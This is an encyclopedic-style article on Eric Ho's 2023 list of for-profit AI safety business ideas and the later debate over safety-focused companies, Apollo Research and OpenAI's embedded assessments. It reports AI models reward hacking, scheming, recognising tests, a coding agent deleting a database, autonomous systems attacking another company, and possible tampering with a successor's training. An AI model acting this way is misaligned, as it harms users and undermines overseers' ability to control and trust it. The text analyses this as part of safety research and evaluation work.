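# Eric Ho's 2023 list of for-profit AI alignment company ideas

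## The post and its eleven business ideas

*Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), by Eric Ho, lists eleven businesses that a founder could start to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer while earning money. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AI safety is the broader work of preventing harm from them, but Ho uses the two terms interchangeably. He published the list on 14 December 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers who worry about advanced AI. He also posted it on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. He called it a "brain dump" and asked readers for more ideas.

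In 2016 Ho co-founded RippleMatch, which matches students and recent graduates with employers, after what Contrary Research, an investor's research site, describes as a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale. In June 2022 RippleMatch (2022) announced a $45 million investment led by Goldman Sachs Asset Management and named SAP, General Mills and Amazon among its customers. Ho says it has raised about $80 million in total and that its customers include roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. He left in 2023 out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. At the end of the post, he said he would start his own organisation in 2024 and hoped to begin hiring around April. That organisation became Goodfire, a company studying the internal workings of AI models.

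### Why companies

Ho thought companies would add to the work of charities and government regulation, though he did not claim they were better. They might attract people who would never join a research charity and investors who would never donate to one. He had in mind largely venture capital, which investors put into young companies in exchange for shares, hoping for very large growth. A company with such investors can grow much faster than a charity, which is limited by what its donors will give. Ho therefore thought the field could hold far more safety organisations than donors alone would fund.

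Ho included a market forecast, which matters to investors. He expected spending on risk and compliance (meeting laws and standards) to rise along with revenue from generative AI, which produces text and images. Comparing AI with finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that this spending would come to "mid to high single digit percentages" of all spending on AI, or about $5 billion to $9 billion of every $100 billion. He gave no figures for the two industries, so readers cannot check the comparison.

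Customers in that market mostly want ordinary safety. A bank buys compliance software to stop its chatbot from misinforming customers, not to keep humans in control of AI. Ho accepted this, and wrote that many startups would need to begin with short-term concerns, which would position them to tackle long-term risks. His argument depends heavily on that step, but he asserted it without showing how a firm would get from the first kind of work to the second. He did concede that some of his ideas address catastrophic risk more directly than others.

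Ho also cautioned that the approach is riskier because most venture-backed companies fail. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) worry about the "very narrow band" of technologies that fit what venture investors require. This may be why so much of Ho's list is business software, which a company can sell to more customers without hiring at the same rate.

### Testing, attacking, auditing and watching models

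Ho grouped his first four ideas under robustness, which means a system keeps behaving properly when inputs are odd or hostile. All four concern large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT.

The simplest idea is software for testing LLMs. A programmer can usually test ordinary software by checking that a given input produces a known output. An LLM may word its answer differently each time, and a new version may do worse on a task that the old one handled well. Ho proposed an online subscription service for companies that deploy LLMs. It would generate test cases, store them and rerun them on each version to catch any decline in performance. Customers could also choose ready-made benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from a marketplace, such as a collection of common hostile prompts. He had the impression that most companies used no software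 for this. He said the service would reduce bad results in everyday use, but he did not link this to preventing catastrophe.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. Software companies already pay experts to try to break into their systems, which is called penetration testing, and Ho wanted the same for language models. The firm would employ the best human attackers it could find and train an attacking LLM, probably drawing on several frontier models (the most capable at a given time). It would mainly target misuse and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Customers would include frontier model developers and companies that use LLMs. They would pay a subscription that varied with use, which Ho expected to come in bursts. He wrote that red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling seemed to be the only services the large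 developers wanted at that point, which is relevant well beyond this idea. He thought this market was small but that each customer might pay a lot.

The third business would combine evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, with audits, which are outside checks of whether a company or model meets a stated standard. Ho wanted to sell both to frontier developers and to the companies that deploy their models, covering dangerous capabilities, misuse, security, bias and legal compliance. He included the deployers because checking the original developer is not enough. Developers install many safeguards through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, and a modest amount of further training can remove those safeguards. Part of the product would be software that tracks whether a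 company follows the required practices, much as the firm Vanta does for SOC 2, a standard for protecting customer data, and the rest would be services performed by people.

Ho saw two difficulties with this idea. Nonprofits were offering free evaluations, and governments might mandate their own audits. He also thought that compliance auditing and tests for dangerous capabilities might end up in separate firms, and that the auditor would have the better business because testing for dangerous capabilities would stay "quite manual" for some time. If he was right, the testing is harder to grow than the auditing, even though it is more closely tied to catastrophic risk.

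Monitoring starts once a model is in use. The software would take in every response from a customer's LLM, show failures on a dashboard and alert a person in real time when something looked wrong. It would also measure drift and help developers find faults. Ho compared it to Datadog, whose software tracks how other companies' applications are running. He was confident that such a business would exist and that the market would be crowded. Arthur and Arize, startups that monitored older kinds of machine learning, were among those that had raised roughly $50 million to $100 million and were moving into LLMs, and Datadog already had the customers. Ho hoped that monitoring might provide a warning shot, an early sign of a dangerous capability in real use, though he expected customers to watch mostly for mundane things.

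### Products for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account, instead of only answering a question. This is the most dated part of the post. Ho based his assessment on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which he thought could not quite plan well enough for most economically valuable multi-step tasks. He called his agent ideas "a bit early" and bet that GPT-5 would bring widespread automation inside companies and handle errands such as booking a flight. He expected companies to then adopt agents quickly to save on labour, and safety problems to follow, including some from agents interacting with one another. He was encouraged by a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which he took to mean that progress on agents was neutral or positive for safety.

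One idea was software for testing AI agents. To test an agent, a developer needs somewhere for it to act, such as a practice copy of a company's booking system where a wrong purchase costs nothing. The software would build, reset and remove these environments automatically, and manage the test cases that run inside them. Ho expected nearly every company that builds agents to need this, but he was unsure whether one product could serve them all, because their working environments differ so much.

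He also proposed a framework (a ready-made base on which programmers build) in which the developer defines in advance what an agent may do in each situation. An agent that handles refunds might be allowed only to look up an order, repay a sum below some limit or pass the case to a person. The language model chooses from that list, but the list itself follows from rules that a human can read, which is why Ho called the set of actions "deterministic".

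The obstacle was OpenAI's own framework for building on its models. Ho thought OpenAI might put consumers and ease of use first and neglect what businesses need, and that a framework able to run on any developer's model would have an advantage. Ho claimed the future would be safer if the proposed framework became the standard way to build agents in companies, so the safety benefit depends on how widely companies adopt it.

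### Cybersecurity

Ho expected agents to get better at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and AI-written scams and automated searches for those weaknesses to increase sharply. He proposed putting a security agent on every device to silently watch what the user does, read incoming email and listen to calls. If it detected a likely attack, it could show a warning, cut off the interaction or quietly notify the company's IT staff. Companies would be the main buyers, but Ho also imagined families installing it on a grandmother's phone. He did not discuss the loss of privacy from this monitoring, or what an attacker who took control of the agent would gain.

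Ho claimed that a security agent could help power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure withstand attacks, and could make it harder to steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so theft could undo much of a careful developer's work. The post mentions protecting weights only as a benefit of the security agent. None of the eleven businesses would sell protection for the servers where developers keep their weights, or controls on which employees can access them.

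Endpoint and application monitoring, the other security idea, would protect the operators of websites and online platforms. (An endpoint is a device, such as a laptop, at the edge of a network.) Language models would read usage logs and records of mouse movement to detect intruders or misbehaving bots, then isolate them. Ho thought bots would be fairly easy to spot unless they used technology to evade detection. That exception is a large one, because determined attackers are likely to use such technology. This idea is the shortest entry on his list.

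### Businesses built around research

The remaining ideas are closer to research, and the first is more a strategy than a product. Ho suggested a company that automates some job and puts safety at its core, as he thought the AI developer Anthropic did. It would choose a field where the product cannot work without safety research. For example, software that conducts a recruiter's first phone interview, a task close to Ho's former trade, would have to explain its decisions, above all to show that it was not biased. Software that provides talk therapy would need scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise an AI system whose work they cannot easily check. Employers or patients would pay for the service, and the company would do the research because the service required it. Ho thought the difficulty was finding a field where business success really depends on safety research.

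Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings to explain why it behaves as it does. Ho proposed software to speed up this research, particularly mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the network's computations piece by piece. Researchers would use it, and so might companies that need strong explanations of their models' outputs, perhaps to satisfy a future regulator. He expected the software to be downloadable and probably open source, so the income would come from support, services and extra security for large customers. He warned that the research was at an early stage. Ho himself pursued this idea at Goodfire.

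The last business would supply expert data labelling. Developers of frontier models already paid people to write and rate answers for RLHF, and Ho expected them to need more specialists as models moved into finance, health and law. Experts would also write examples of safe and unsafe behaviour on biological, chemical and nuclear topics for models to learn from. Ho pictured a rival to Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, staffed by graduate students and speakers of languages other than English. A simpler version would be a marketplace where developers find experts themselves. He was unsure how long demand would last, because synthetic data generated by models might replace most of the data people produce.

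### How to set up such a company

Ho's first piece of advice was to earn money in a way consistent with the mission as far as possible. When a reader emphasized this in the comments, Ho agreed that it was "critical" and added that culture and investors also matter.

Ho recommended forming a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the mission of building safe AI. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may weigh other people's interests only so far as doing so benefits the stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction*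 (2026).

Unlike a nonprofit, a PBC can pay its profits out to shareholders. It also differs from a "B Corp", a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that complete its assessment and pay a fee. The law professors who spoke to Engadget for *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* agreed that PBC law does little to hold a company to its purpose, and one said that much depends on what the company's own documents add. The text of the law supports their view. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. Members of the public cannot sue over a failure to balance the three interests. Stockholders can, but they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them or, if the company trades on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less.

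A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026. Investors had lent money to a private PBC on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the case. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court held that PBC directors who sell control of the company cannot aim simply for the best price, and that the law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and did not act in a way no sensible person would approve. This protects a board that turns down money for the sake of safety, but it also appears to protect a board that puts revenue first after weighing the matter properly.

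Ho granted that stronger governance structures might be preferable, but advised against them because of what he called the "OpenAI debacle", which had ended about two weeks before he posted. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit arm and had no duty to earn investors a return. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a board seat. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and that within five days OpenAI had agreed in principle to bring him back and replace the board. Ho concluded that unusual governance would now make it hard to raise money, with little benefit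 for organisations that "do not pose much catastrophic risk themselves".

That last condition limits the advice to firms such as the eleven on his list, so the advice is not an argument against strong controls on a developer of frontier models. OpenAI later combined the two approaches. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit still appoints that company's directors and can replace them at any time. Ho followed his own recommendation: Salesforce Ventures, an investor, describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation.

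Because nobody knows how AI will develop, Ho wanted each company to bet on a single strong assumption and depend as little as possible on other assumptions. He acknowledged that it is hard to advance safety without also advancing capabilities (what models are able to do), usability or deployment. For example, software that makes agents reliable also makes them easier to sell, and expert labels can make a model more useful as well as safer. Ho wrote that advancing safety and capabilities together is better than advancing capabilities alone. That comparison favours his companies partly because it leaves out a slower rollout, which is the relevant alternative if a safety product brings powerful models into wide use sooner.

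## The case for safety-focused companies and the case against

Ho's post drew 19 comments on LessWrong, including his own replies, and one short, approving comment on the EA Forum. Most of the LessWrong commenters offered introductions or more business ideas, but there was also a warning from Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. People were still quoting his comment in 2026 when they argued about safety-focused companies (for-profit businesses whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI).

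### Hobbhahn's warning

Apollo was then a non-profit and had spent some time considering both non-profit and for-profit structures. Hobbhahn advised founders to make very sure that whatever earns the money also increases safety, because the work that makes money and the work that improves safety can be similar at first and diverge later.

A company that builds a product only to pay for its safety research may well still put its best people on the product, since it may not survive without it. This can happen even if nobody cancels the research. Hobbhahn thought the forces pulling towards profit, such as investors, status and growth, were much more tangible than those pulling towards safety.

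Or suppose a company sells evaluations and wants to test frontier models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. Only a few developers build these models, while many businesses use ordinary models and will pay well for tests of their own applications. The company would then earn more from work that is less useful for safety.

Hobbhahn also worried that each of these steps is easy to rationalise. A founder can always say, sometimes correctly, that revenue helps the organisation grow and hire. But the steps are hard to reverse, because some investors are interested only in the product and some employees only want to ship it. He still thought profitable safety work was possible, though hard. It would require safety and profit goals that stay compatible when things go badly, a team that resists the profit incentive, and funders who believe in the mission.

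Management scholars call this problem mission drift, an organisation's gradual move from its founding purpose towards whatever pays. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes "differentiated" social enterprises, whose sales fund separate charitable work, from "integrated" ones, whose sales directly serve the social mission. Hobbhahn's research group with a side product is differentiated and his evaluator is integrated, yet he expected drift in both. Choosing a product close to the mission, as Ho advised, therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

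OpenAI is the usual cautionary example. Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, noticed that the company had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The older statement also described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to Fortune (2026), the new one gives the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A change of wording is weak evidence about conduct. OpenAI also builds frontier models, which none of Ho's eleven businesses would do, so those businesses would face different temptations.

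### The reply about money

One commenter replied that Hobbhahn's points were all versions of the claim that people could do better alignment work if they did not have to worry about profits. The commenter agreed that this was true for people with another source of funds, but said most had none, and asked whether their alternative was to work a day job and do alignment work at night.

In 2023 there was some evidence that alignment research was short of money. Under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), a commenter from the research non-profit FAR wrote that FAR could definitely use more money, and that most of the field's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. Relying on so few donors is also dangerous. The FTX Future Fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months when it collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI Safety should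 be for-profit?* (2026). But the commenter from FAR would still rather have gained a good enough researcher than a donor, so researchers were in short supply too.

Another reader of Ho's post argued that people should compare their scientific ability with that of other applicants for the same grants, and that those whose strengths lie in engineering or business should look for other ways to help. On this view, a company is a reasonable choice for people whom donors would turn down, rather than for researchers they would gladly fund.

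Ho did not dispute the warning, and he called Hobbhahn's point about the business model critical. Neither explained how an outsider could tell a company that had kept its purpose from one that had rationalised abandoning it.

In other threads, one reader wanted AI auditing to protect the world's infrastructure, as auditing does in finance, and saw evaluations as a weaker version, like the "reviews" that accountants do under looser conflict-of-interest rules. But auditors need a standard, the reader said, and there was not yet a theory of alignment to base one on. Another thought Ho had missed digital identity, including ways to prove that an account belongs to a human or that a particular AI agent produced a document, and Ho agreed that this was important. A third saw AI agents as a huge business opportunity that could pay for alignment research, but called the trade-off "highly debatable".

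The most sceptical commenter questioned building on language models at all, an objection that would undercut most of Ho's list. The commenter argued that if nobody can ever make these models controllable or interpretable, it might not make sense for people worried about safety to join the race to develop them, and other kinds of AI would be worth pursuing even with a small chance of success.

### Whether customers are a useful guide

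Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, is asked about starting companies so often that she published a standard answer, which is that people can start one but should try a non-profit first. She argues that non-profits distort their founders' incentives slightly, because founders try to please donors. But donors usually want to improve the world too, so the work shifts only towards what they think would help. Companies distort incentives "massively", because most customers buy things to improve their own lives immediately rather than to improve the world.

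Woods accepted that a company may raise far more money and so move faster. She objected that moving fast in the wrong direction is useless, and that people in this field can easily make things worse while believing they are helping. She made an exception for founders whom the few large donors have rejected, a situation that the commenter who answered Hobbhahn had treated as the norm.

Dave Orr replied to Woods that non-profits often do things that sound good to funders but have no effect on the world. Their results are hard to measure and they receive funding once a year, so they rarely get feedback, whereas a business hears from its customers at once. The response was that customers can tell a company whether it solved their immediate problem, but not whether it made AI safer. The counterargument was that, for example, even a great evaluation for detecting autonomy in AI agents achieves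 nothing if no laboratory adopts it, so winning customers is part of the safety work for such a product. The last objection was that the evaluation may not measure anything relevant to catastrophe, in which case its adoption would only feel like progress.

Both sides are partly right. An evaluation has to be good and people have to use it, but revenue is evidence only that people use it. A company needs another way to find out whether its evaluation is good, and its customers may be unable to tell.

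### Calls for more companies

In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), AE Studio made a more ambitious case than Ho had, and thanked him for his feedback. AE Studio is a consulting business that also works on alignment and hoped to launch its own startups. It argued that companies would bring in new money and train teams that could later take on other problems, and that successful founders would become the next investors and donors. It advised founders who cannot tell whether alignment as a whole is advancing to choose a smaller problem and judge their progress by customers' opinions. In a footnote, AE Studio conceded that these opinions show what society believes about the problem rather than its actual state.

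It also answered the objection that safety startups might speed up capabilities, arguing that their contribution would be negligible because so many more people already work on capabilities. One of the co-authors guessed in the comments that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving progress on safety. The co-author gave no calculation for those numbers and admitted that the alternatives are hard to estimate. AE Studio also cited its own survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom rejected the view that alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities "should not be done". The survey suggests that most respondents accept the risk, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is.

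One reader objected that a founder has only one startup, while an investor can back many and withstand most of them failing. Another expected alignment companies to make their money mainly by selling themselves to a large AI developer that urgently needed their expertise. That would discourage them from publishing their findings, and published research is much of what a non-profit laboratory contributes.

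In July 2026, Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* pointed out that customers pay companies only for "excludable" goods, meaning goods that a seller can withhold from anyone who does not pay. Manifund is a non-profit platform through which donors fund projects, and it supports itself mostly by charging a 5% fee. Software that protects a bank's chatbot is excludable, but a lower chance of human extinction benefits everybody, whether or not they paid. A safety-focused company therefore has to earn its revenue from whatever private benefit its work brings customers, such as fewer embarrassing failures. This is a better explanation of the drift that Hobbhahn described than founders' weakness is.

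Manifund still favoured companies when someone who benefits can pay. Donors take three to twelve months to respond and must guess what would help other people, while customers respond within days or even seconds and know what they want. Companies can also grow without waiting for a small group of trusted grantmakers, whose number cannot grow a hundredfold even if the money does.

Some of Manifund's reasoning is looser. It estimated that tax-deductible donations give a non-profit about 59% more money, assuming a 37% tax rate, and thought an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth "way more" than that. The extra chance raises expected size by 90%, which is more than 59% but not hugely so, and the advantage disappears if the extra chance is below about 6.5%.

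Manifund would leave several kinds of work to non-profits, including research for publication, public advocacy and help for people who cannot pay. It added that a watchdog for AI laboratories probably should not take their money. This objection applies to Ho's evaluation and auditing business, which would charge the frontier developers it checks.

An employee of Longview, a philanthropic organisation, objected on the EA Forum that the Manifund piece said too little about the drawbacks of companies. The employee also thought donations might soon become abundant, which would make this an unusually good time to found an ambitious non-profit. Carol, the piece's main author, doubted that more money would be enough, since grantmakers may hold back mainly for fear of funding harmful or poor projects. If the Longview employee is right about donations, the best reply to Hobbhahn's 2023 warning is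 now much weaker, because it rested on the shortage of funds.

### Whether drift is always bad

Mawby and Landes (2026) wrote *AI Safety Needs Startups* on behalf of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. They accepted that many startups with a strong safety purpose will slide into capabilities work or neighbouring markets, but called mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a bad idea. They argued that grant-funded researchers can spend years on the wrong problem, while a company with no customers learns that it has made a mistake and changes course.

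However, a founder cannot tell from poor sales whether the product was useless or protected people who were not paying for it. With catastrophic risk, the second explanation will often be plausible, for the reason Manifund gave.

A commenter under the BlueDot piece said that safety companies had a very bad record of keeping to their principles. Someone replied that there were too few examples to establish a pattern. In the discussion *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* (2025), one participant similarly wrote that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, but when questioned narrowed the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier models. Haize Labs and Gray Swan, which work on making models resist jailbreaks, came up in the same discussion as firms doing good work.

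A critic made a more specific prediction in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), written by a founder who works at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The critic expected young founders to end up selling reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which developers train models, to the big laboratories. The author knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, against about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Those 150 include charities, so the comparison does not show what share of safety companies drift into this business. The critic replied that selling environments had only just become highly profitable and offered to bet that many more startups would follow.

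### Hobbhahn's 2026 essay

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. In *The case for AGI safety products*, published alongside the announcement, Hobbhahn (2026) argued that some products both earn a profit and make AGI meaningfully safer. He used AGI to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He was less sure that his arguments held for AI far beyond human ability.

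Ho's main argument is that in some fields the market now rewards roughly the work that AI safety needs. For this to hold, lessons from current systems must carry over to future ones, which he thought likely because he expected AGI to be a scaled-up version of current models. Lessons from common problems must also carry over to extreme ones. For example, access controls that keep out a malicious employee can also restrain a model that is working against its owners, and a well-calibrated monitor can learn to look for new kinds of failure. A company could then improve its methods quickly on problems that many customers have and apply them to the rare ones that matter most.

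Hobbhahn also argued that safety companies would have a large market. If AI takes over much of the economy, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe. He compared this with IT security, which he put at about 5% to 10% of the IT market, close to the share Ho had guessed for risk and compliance. Private firms and governments have usually been the most influential actors in a field, and Hobbhahn wanted the leading safety firms to be ones that cared about extreme risks.

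Third, he expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would supply such sums faster than donors.

Finally, he answered the objection that ordinary businesses will provide safety anyway if it is profitable. He thought they would do so years too late and lack the expertise. Andon Labs, another advocate of safety startups, expected people to pay once they start "feeling these pains". Hobbhahn was concerned that some harms have to be prevented before anybody feels them, so a company needs its own theory of what could go wrong.

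He named five suitable fields: evaluations, the monitoring and control of agents, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security. All five appear in some form on Ho's list. He excluded almost all theoretical work and most work on AI governance, because the need for a business case would push an organisation in those fields into doing something else. He thought research that could earn a little money, but never enough to interest investors, belonged in a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation.

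He thought such products were a good idea "if and only if" the incentives they created aligned with safety and meaningfully increased it. Otherwise, the company gets "pulled sideways". For example, labs might ask a company that sells safety evaluations for capability tests and training environments instead, because those are worth more to them. He thought monitoring most clearly met this condition, but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

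This is mostly consistent with what he wrote in 2023, because it applies the same test to changed facts. He had never said that profitable safety work was impossible, and he repeated his old warnings at length, including the one about rationalisation, which he said worried him personally. But he thought the facts had changed because, since late 2024, models had begun to show early forms of the failures that theorists had predicted, including reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training) and scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Ordinary customers had begun to meet such problems too, as when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a database.

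Hobbhahn did change his view on one point. In 2023 he used an evaluator's ordinary customers as his example of what leads a company astray. By 2026 he thought they could be a source of data and practice, provided that the lessons transferred to safety work. Outsiders can't easily check that condition, and a drifting company would make the same sort of argument. Hobbhahn recognized this when he listed "building monitors for non-safety failure modes teaches you how to build better monitors" among the tempting excuses, while admitting that it might be true. The essay is consistent with his earlier comment, but it cannot by itself show that Apollo has passed the test.

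A commenter who was considering building safety monitors raised a different concern, that the monitors might in practice make AI reliable enough for business. The commenter asked whether companies without them would deploy less AI because they knew it was unreliable, making AI less profitable. Hobbhahn judged the risk low and the benefits high. He accepted that good monitors would probably make commercial applications more capable. But he thought they were very unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time, and that helping developers outside the laboratories write code faster would do little harm.

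The commenter pressed the point about money, arguing that if AI sells better, developing the underlying models becomes more profitable too. Hobbhahn's answer covers whether a monitor helps engineers build a stronger model, but not whether it helps pay for one. Another reader, commenting on the BlueDot piece, went further and called AI's mistakes "an important brake" that safety companies would help release. The reply was that money and national security drive the race between laboratories, and that better safety techniques would have little effect on it.

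### Two disagreements that evidence can bear on

Some of this dispute depends on things nobody can yet observe, such as whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more powerful ones. But companies of the kind Ho proposed have now operated long enough to provide evidence on two points.

One question is whether customers want the work that reduces the largest risks. Ho expected firms to begin with everyday safety and move towards catastrophic risk. Woods and, in 2023, Hobbhahn feared that customers would keep firms working on everyday safety or pull them even further from catastrophic risk. Relevant evidence includes what these firms sell, who buys it and who pays for tests of frontier models.

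The other disagreement is over whether the products make AI safer or mainly make it more capable and easier to sell. Good sales don't settle the question. For example, a bank that buys a monitor so that it can trust an AI agent with its accounts has paid for safety, but it has also started using an agent it might otherwise not have used.

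## Whether customers pay for the testing and security work that matters most

### The size of the market

Ho expected spending on risk and compliance to grow "extremely quickly over the coming decade", so his forecast still has years to run. If an AI developer's customers spent $50 billion a year on its models, five to nine per cent of that would be $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion. A supplier that won a hundredth of the lower sum would take in $25 million a year, enough to support a business.

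The calculation depends on what counts as AI spending. Customers' fees help pay for a developer's chips, so adding fees to chip spending counts some of the money twice. Much compliance spending also goes to banks' and hospitals' own staff rather than to outside suppliers. Most importantly, the forecast groups bias checks on recruiting software with tests of whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer. Ho could be right about the total even if hardly anyone pays for work like the sabotage tests. The products and customers of the firms doing that work are better evidence of demand for it.

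### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had legally housed it, and becoming a public benefit corporation. The first reason it gave was "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations on frontier models, which it expected a non-profit would struggle to meet at scale. Apollo sells these services, and it named no customers and gave no revenue figures to support the claim.

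Investors evidently believed some of it. They offered Apollo more money than it took in its seed round, the first large sale of shares in a young company. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and Apollo did not publish the amount. But the money was for building products, so the round gives little evidence of whether anybody will pay for the research.

Apollo's first product is software that lets companies observe and control AI coding agents. A separate team builds it, and Apollo planned to start with companies leading in making or using agents, then adapt the tools for a broader market. Donors still cover part of the cost of Apollo's governance work and some of its research. So this resembles the research group with a side product that Hobbhahn warned about in 2023, though having separate teams makes it easier to see what staff are working on.

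Apollo kept testing frontier models after the change. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with earlier OpenAI models and with versions saved before release. But that was only six months after the change, and Apollo always planned to move towards ordinary business customers later. That move will not in itself show that the company has reduced its focus on frontier risks. A better sign would be a fall in the share of its people who work on them.

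Apollo also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer from the non-profit, and the new company bought it at that price. If the non-profit had given the intellectual property away, money donated for public benefit would in effect have gone to the company's shareholders. Apollo had not settled the non-profit's future in detail, but said the remaining funds would serve its original mission, for example by supporting research on scheming or on how to govern the risk of losing control of AI.

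The most unusual part of the new structure is a pair of "mission seats" on the board. Their holders must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. This goes further than the balancing the law requires of every PBC director. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development.

At the time of the announcement, one of the board's three seats was a mission seat. If the board grows to six, two will be mission seats, so mission directors would hold a third of the votes in either case. Kokotajlo can cast the deciding vote when the other two directors disagree, and he can question a plan before the company carries it out. But the other two can outvote him when they agree, and the announcement describes no veto. It also doesn't specify who appoints or removes mission directors, which would matter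 a great deal if the investors wanted to replace one.

The board seats are also poorly suited to preventing slow drift, because a board votes on selling the company or raising money but seldom on whether a good engineer spends the next quarter on the monitor or on an evaluation. Even full legal control may not be enough, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Apollo said it was working on further mechanisms.

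### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In November 2026 OpenAI gave similar work to Apollo and two non-profits, METR and Transluce, under one programme. Goodfire, Ho's company, was the fourth participant. This is a rare chance to compare a safety-focused company with non-profits dealing with the same developer.

The work is embedded assessment, in which an outside team examines a developer from inside, with access to its internal models and records. Evaluators had usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. A developer may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage before then, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures,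 such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can test those by questioning the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

The argument grew stronger earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Anthropic then promised to admit embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised such evaluators "employee-like access".

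OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four participants on 16 November. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) collected statements with further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest account of any of the agreements.

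| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Non-profit |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | How well do OpenAI's own evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected evaluations and past transcripts |
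| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may disclose about limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm a statement | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

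Apollo will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI used models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. The first report will cover training, and the second will cover the rest. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

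METR's first assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR is free to set its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI will let it sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did and the monitoring logs. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

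Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Apollo will also use OpenAI's computing resources. Apollo has an interest in the relationship beyond whatever it receives for the pilot, because it wants to sell monitoring tools to companies at the frontier of building agents, and OpenAI is one of them.

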